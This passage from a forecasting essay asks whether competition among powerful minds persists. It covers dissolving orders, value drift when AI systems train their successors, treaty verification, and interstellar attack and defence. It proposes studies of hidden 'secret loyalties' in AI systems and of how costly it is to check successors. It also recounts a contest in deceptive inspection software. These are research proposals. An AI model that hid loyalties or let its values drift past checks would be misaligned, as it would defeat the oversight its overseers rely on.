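Deciding afterwards whether competition won would also be hard. Minds that evolved to love work might sincerely say they would have chosen a world of endless work. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explains that he means a choice made in advance. He expects the agents living in almost any future to think it reasonable. To test the forecast fairly, someone would therefore have to record what powerful people wanted before the change began.

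Assadi adds that choosing the future requires knowing what effects an action today will have millions of years from now, which may never be possible. A world government could stop all unwanted competition and still mistakenly produce a future nobody wanted.

### Orders that dissolve

Ann's tree treats each outcome as final, but governments can collapse and treaties can fail. Assadi notes that even a world government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time before the Earth stops supporting life. If a billion years remain, that fraction is 0.1%.

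If competition lasts 1,000 years on average before some order ends it, and an order lasts 10,000 years on average before it dissolves, a full cycle averages 11,000 years. Competition then takes up about 9% of the time in the long run (1,000 ÷ 11,000). If orders never dissolve, there is only one period of competition, and its share of the time shrinks toward zero.

If a permanent order takes 1,000 years to form, competition lasts for about 0.1% of a million years. If the order takes 10,000 years to form, competition lasts for 1%. This tenfold delay makes much less difference than giving the order a 1 in 10,000 chance of dissolving each year. Carla and Dev could therefore disagree by thousands of years about when a permanent order will begin and still make nearly the same forecast for the year one million, but their forecasts will be far apart if they disagree about whether it can ever dissolve.

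Competition could matter more than its 9% share of the time suggests. In the earlier example of two lineages, the one that started with 1% of resources and grew slightly faster needed about 4,600 years to draw level. If each order freezes the shares and the faster lineage gains only between orders, it will draw level after about 51,000 years, provided resources can keep changing hands. To prevent this, each order would have to reverse the gains made before it formed.

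These figures also assume that a new order can always replace an old one. That may be impossible once groups have left for distant stars in different directions. If an order dissolves after that and defenders have no advantage, competition could last for nearly all the remaining time.

### Whether successors can inherit values exactly

A permanent order needs successors that share its values, and so do agents who plan to compete now and spend later. One essayist describes three ways the values of advanced AI systems might develop:

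- One system improves itself far faster than everyone else, settles on a fixed goal and shapes the future to suit it.
- Many systems design their own successors and pass on their values perfectly, so the original mix of values lasts.
- Many systems design successors but can't pass on their values perfectly, so competition and chance keep changing what powerful minds want.

In the first two, competition stops affecting which values dominate. The essayist gives a chance of over 30% that competition will instead continue indefinitely, at least to some degree. We can't compare this directly with Ann's 20.5%, because the essayist's figure includes worlds where a single government rules but the groups within it still compete.

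The argument for continuing competition is based on a point that Carlsmith also mentions, that preventing values from drifting takes resources. Suppose a careful lineage uses a twentieth of its investment to check its successors and grows at 1.9% a year, while a careless one skips the checks and grows at 2%. After 4,600 years, the ratio of the careless lineage's resources to the careful one's will have grown about 100-fold. The careless lineage will then own most of the resources, though its later members may not share its founder's values.

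Selection wouldn't favour complete carelessness either, because a lineage whose members had nothing in common wouldn't spread any particular values. The essayist therefore expects selection to favour a middle level of care. That level would be lower near new territory or new technology, where speed helps most and successors are hardest to check.

A critic replied that minds powerful enough to take stars apart would need very few resources to check a successor, compared with what a hostile one could destroy, and would have to solve most of the problem only once. The essayist answered that checking may get harder as minds become more capable. A superintelligence could almost certainly check a human-sized mind in five minutes, but perhaps not another superintelligence. In effect, they disagree about whether the share of resources spent on checking will shrink as minds become more capable.

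Researchers could start to measure this now. They could give an AI system a goal, have it train a successor, and repeat the process for 100 generations. They would then test whether the last system still pursued the goal in situations the first had never faced, and compare the share of resources needed to check weaker and stronger systems. If goals often drifted, or if that share rose as systems became more capable, continuing competition would look more likely.

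Success would be weaker evidence than failure. If each of the 100 handovers had a 3% chance of failure, all 100 would still succeed about 5% of the time. Even with a failure rate of 0.1%, the original values would have only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 handovers. Such experiments could therefore cast doubt on permanence within a few years, but they couldn't come close to establishing it.

### Evidence about coordination and conquest

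Coordination between independent powers depends largely on whether they can share information and keep promises. Assadi illustrates both problems with war. If two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning, they can divide what they both want 60–40 without fighting. But they may not agree on the odds, because a country that reveals its weapons may help its enemy counter them. And once the stronger country has its 60%, it may use its new strength to demand more.

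Technology might help rivals uphold a treaty. Cryptography can sometimes prove a fact without revealing anything else, and rivals could jointly build robots to enforce the terms. But one of them could sabotage such a project, as a 2015 programming contest shows. Contestants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that cheated but looked honest to expert readers. The winner's program changed how much of a measurement it compared, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons.

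Researchers could run a similar contest for AI within a year or two. One team would hide a secret loyalty in an AI system, and another team with full access to the system would look for it. As both teams improved, forecasters should raise their estimate of the chance of coordination if the searchers kept winning and lower it if the hiders did.

Evidence from treaties will take longer. Assadi mentions the worldwide campaign to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as a success without a world government. But no country was likely to dominate the world by making more CFCs. A treaty would be better evidence if it held for decades while one of its members could have gained a decisive military lead by breaking it.

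Wealth may also make minds less willing to fight. Suppose a mind's satisfaction is the logarithm of its wealth, and a war would give it an even chance of doubling its wealth or falling to subsistence. At 1.5 times subsistence, winning adds ln 2, or 0.69, and losing takes away ln 1.5, or 0.41, so it should fight. At 1,000 times subsistence, winning still adds 0.69 but losing takes away 6.9, so it should not fight. Assadi warns that this depends on human psychology, which may change. A machine whose satisfaction rises in proportion to the number of titanium cubes it owns would have about as much to gain from the war as to lose, however rich it was. Developers can already test whether AI systems' desire for resources levels off, though later systems may be different.

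Coordination matters less if one country can conquer the rest. Assadi says that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. The 95% figure seems too high. Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same change would take a country from 15% to about 76%. To reach 95%, its output would have to grow more than 100-fold relative to the rest of the world's.

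Even a large lead in output may not be enough for conquest. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its influence, because it has nuclear weapons. Still, forecasters can watch how AI affects growth over the next few decades. They should raise their estimate of the chance of a world government if one country's share of world output rises sharply, and lower it if several powers make similar gains within a few years of one another.

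### Evidence about attack and defence

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of war between two civilisations. Each controls a whole galaxy, and the galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart. The attacker has three main weapons:

- Lasers arrive without warning. On the figures Wiblin gives, the largest could blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond. But the attacker has to aim using light that is 2.5 million years old, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it will miss anything that moves unpredictably.
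- Projectiles travelling at nearly the speed of light can steer as they approach, but the defender has time to see them and only has to push them slightly off course.
- Invasion ships have to slow down, which makes them easy to see. They must also carry fuel for braking, as Millidge explains in an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). If braking takes nine tonnes of fuel for each tonne of ship, the attacker has to accelerate ten tonnes to deliver one.

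Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage, but this is much less clear for neighbouring stars. If a projectile crosses d light-years at a fraction v of the speed of light, the light from its launch arrives d(1/v − 1) years before it does. At 90% of the speed of light, defenders would get about 280,000 years' warning between the two galaxies but only 1.1 years between stars 10 light-years apart. The laser's aim would also be only 20 years out of date instead of 5 million. Gwern's *Colder Wars* describes this kind of conflict, in which the defenders of a solar system see incoming ships too late. Minds from Earth would have to settle many nearby stars before they controlled a galaxy, so attackers might have the advantage in early wars even if defenders had it later.

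Defending against attack from another galaxy would still take effort. In Wiblin's scenario, the defender removes hydrogen from its stars and spreads it among billions of habitats on random orbits. This uses energy less efficiently than collecting starlight would, and anyone living on a planet remains an easy target. Competition would therefore still shape how people lived, even if nobody could conquer them.

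Assadi's third condition requires people to be able to ignore their competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands may once have been able to, because farmers had no ships that could reach them, but better ships ended that protection. *Persistent Path-Dependence* notes that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers learned to overcome them. A defender's advantage probably lasts only if technology stops improving or attackers face distances that better technology can't overcome.

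Today's evidence comes from very different kinds of conflict. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in military technology, mobility and tracking favour attackers in space. This is compatible with Millidge's analysis, because satellites near Earth follow predictable orbits and their attackers are close by.

AI systems depend on computers, so attacks on computers may matter more to them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have a large advantage against critical infrastructure, because they need to find only one flaw and operators may leave software unrepaired for years. But *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that anyone can usefully define a single balance between attack and defence, because the term can refer to costs, damage or vulnerability, among other things.

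A forecaster should choose a measure in advance, such as how much an attacker must spend to seize a dollar's worth of computing power. If this amount rose steadily for ten years while attackers and defenders both had improving AI, that would be evidence that defenders on Earth were gaining the advantage.

Nobody will observe a war between stars for centuries, if ever, but within a few years physicists could simulate attackers and defenders with equal resources at distances of 10, 1,000 and 2,500,000 light-years. If teams that started from different assumptions reached the same result, a fair forecaster should change the third factor, though new physics could overturn that result.

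### Evidence about convergence

Today's AI systems provide little evidence about whether reflection makes values converge, because they learn from much of the same human writing. Any agreement about ethics may come from that shared training data. Researchers could instead train several systems on text without any moral discussion, give them different aims, and let each reflect for a long time in isolation. If the systems came to make the same choices in situations none of them had met in training, a fair forecaster should raise the probability of convergence. Small experiments of this kind may be possible within a few years, but removing moral ideas from enough text to train a capable system would be very hard.

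Competition might also make values more alike. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge argues that human values came from the same Malthusian competition that produced complex life, and are not arbitrary. If similar pressures reliably produce similar values, minds could come to agree without reflecting.

To test whether reflection or competition makes values converge, researchers could let some groups of AI systems reflect without competing, and make others compete for computing power with little time to reflect. If values converged only in the competing groups, this would count against the view that reflection makes them converge. Forecasters should then expect shared values to change again when the conditions of competition change.
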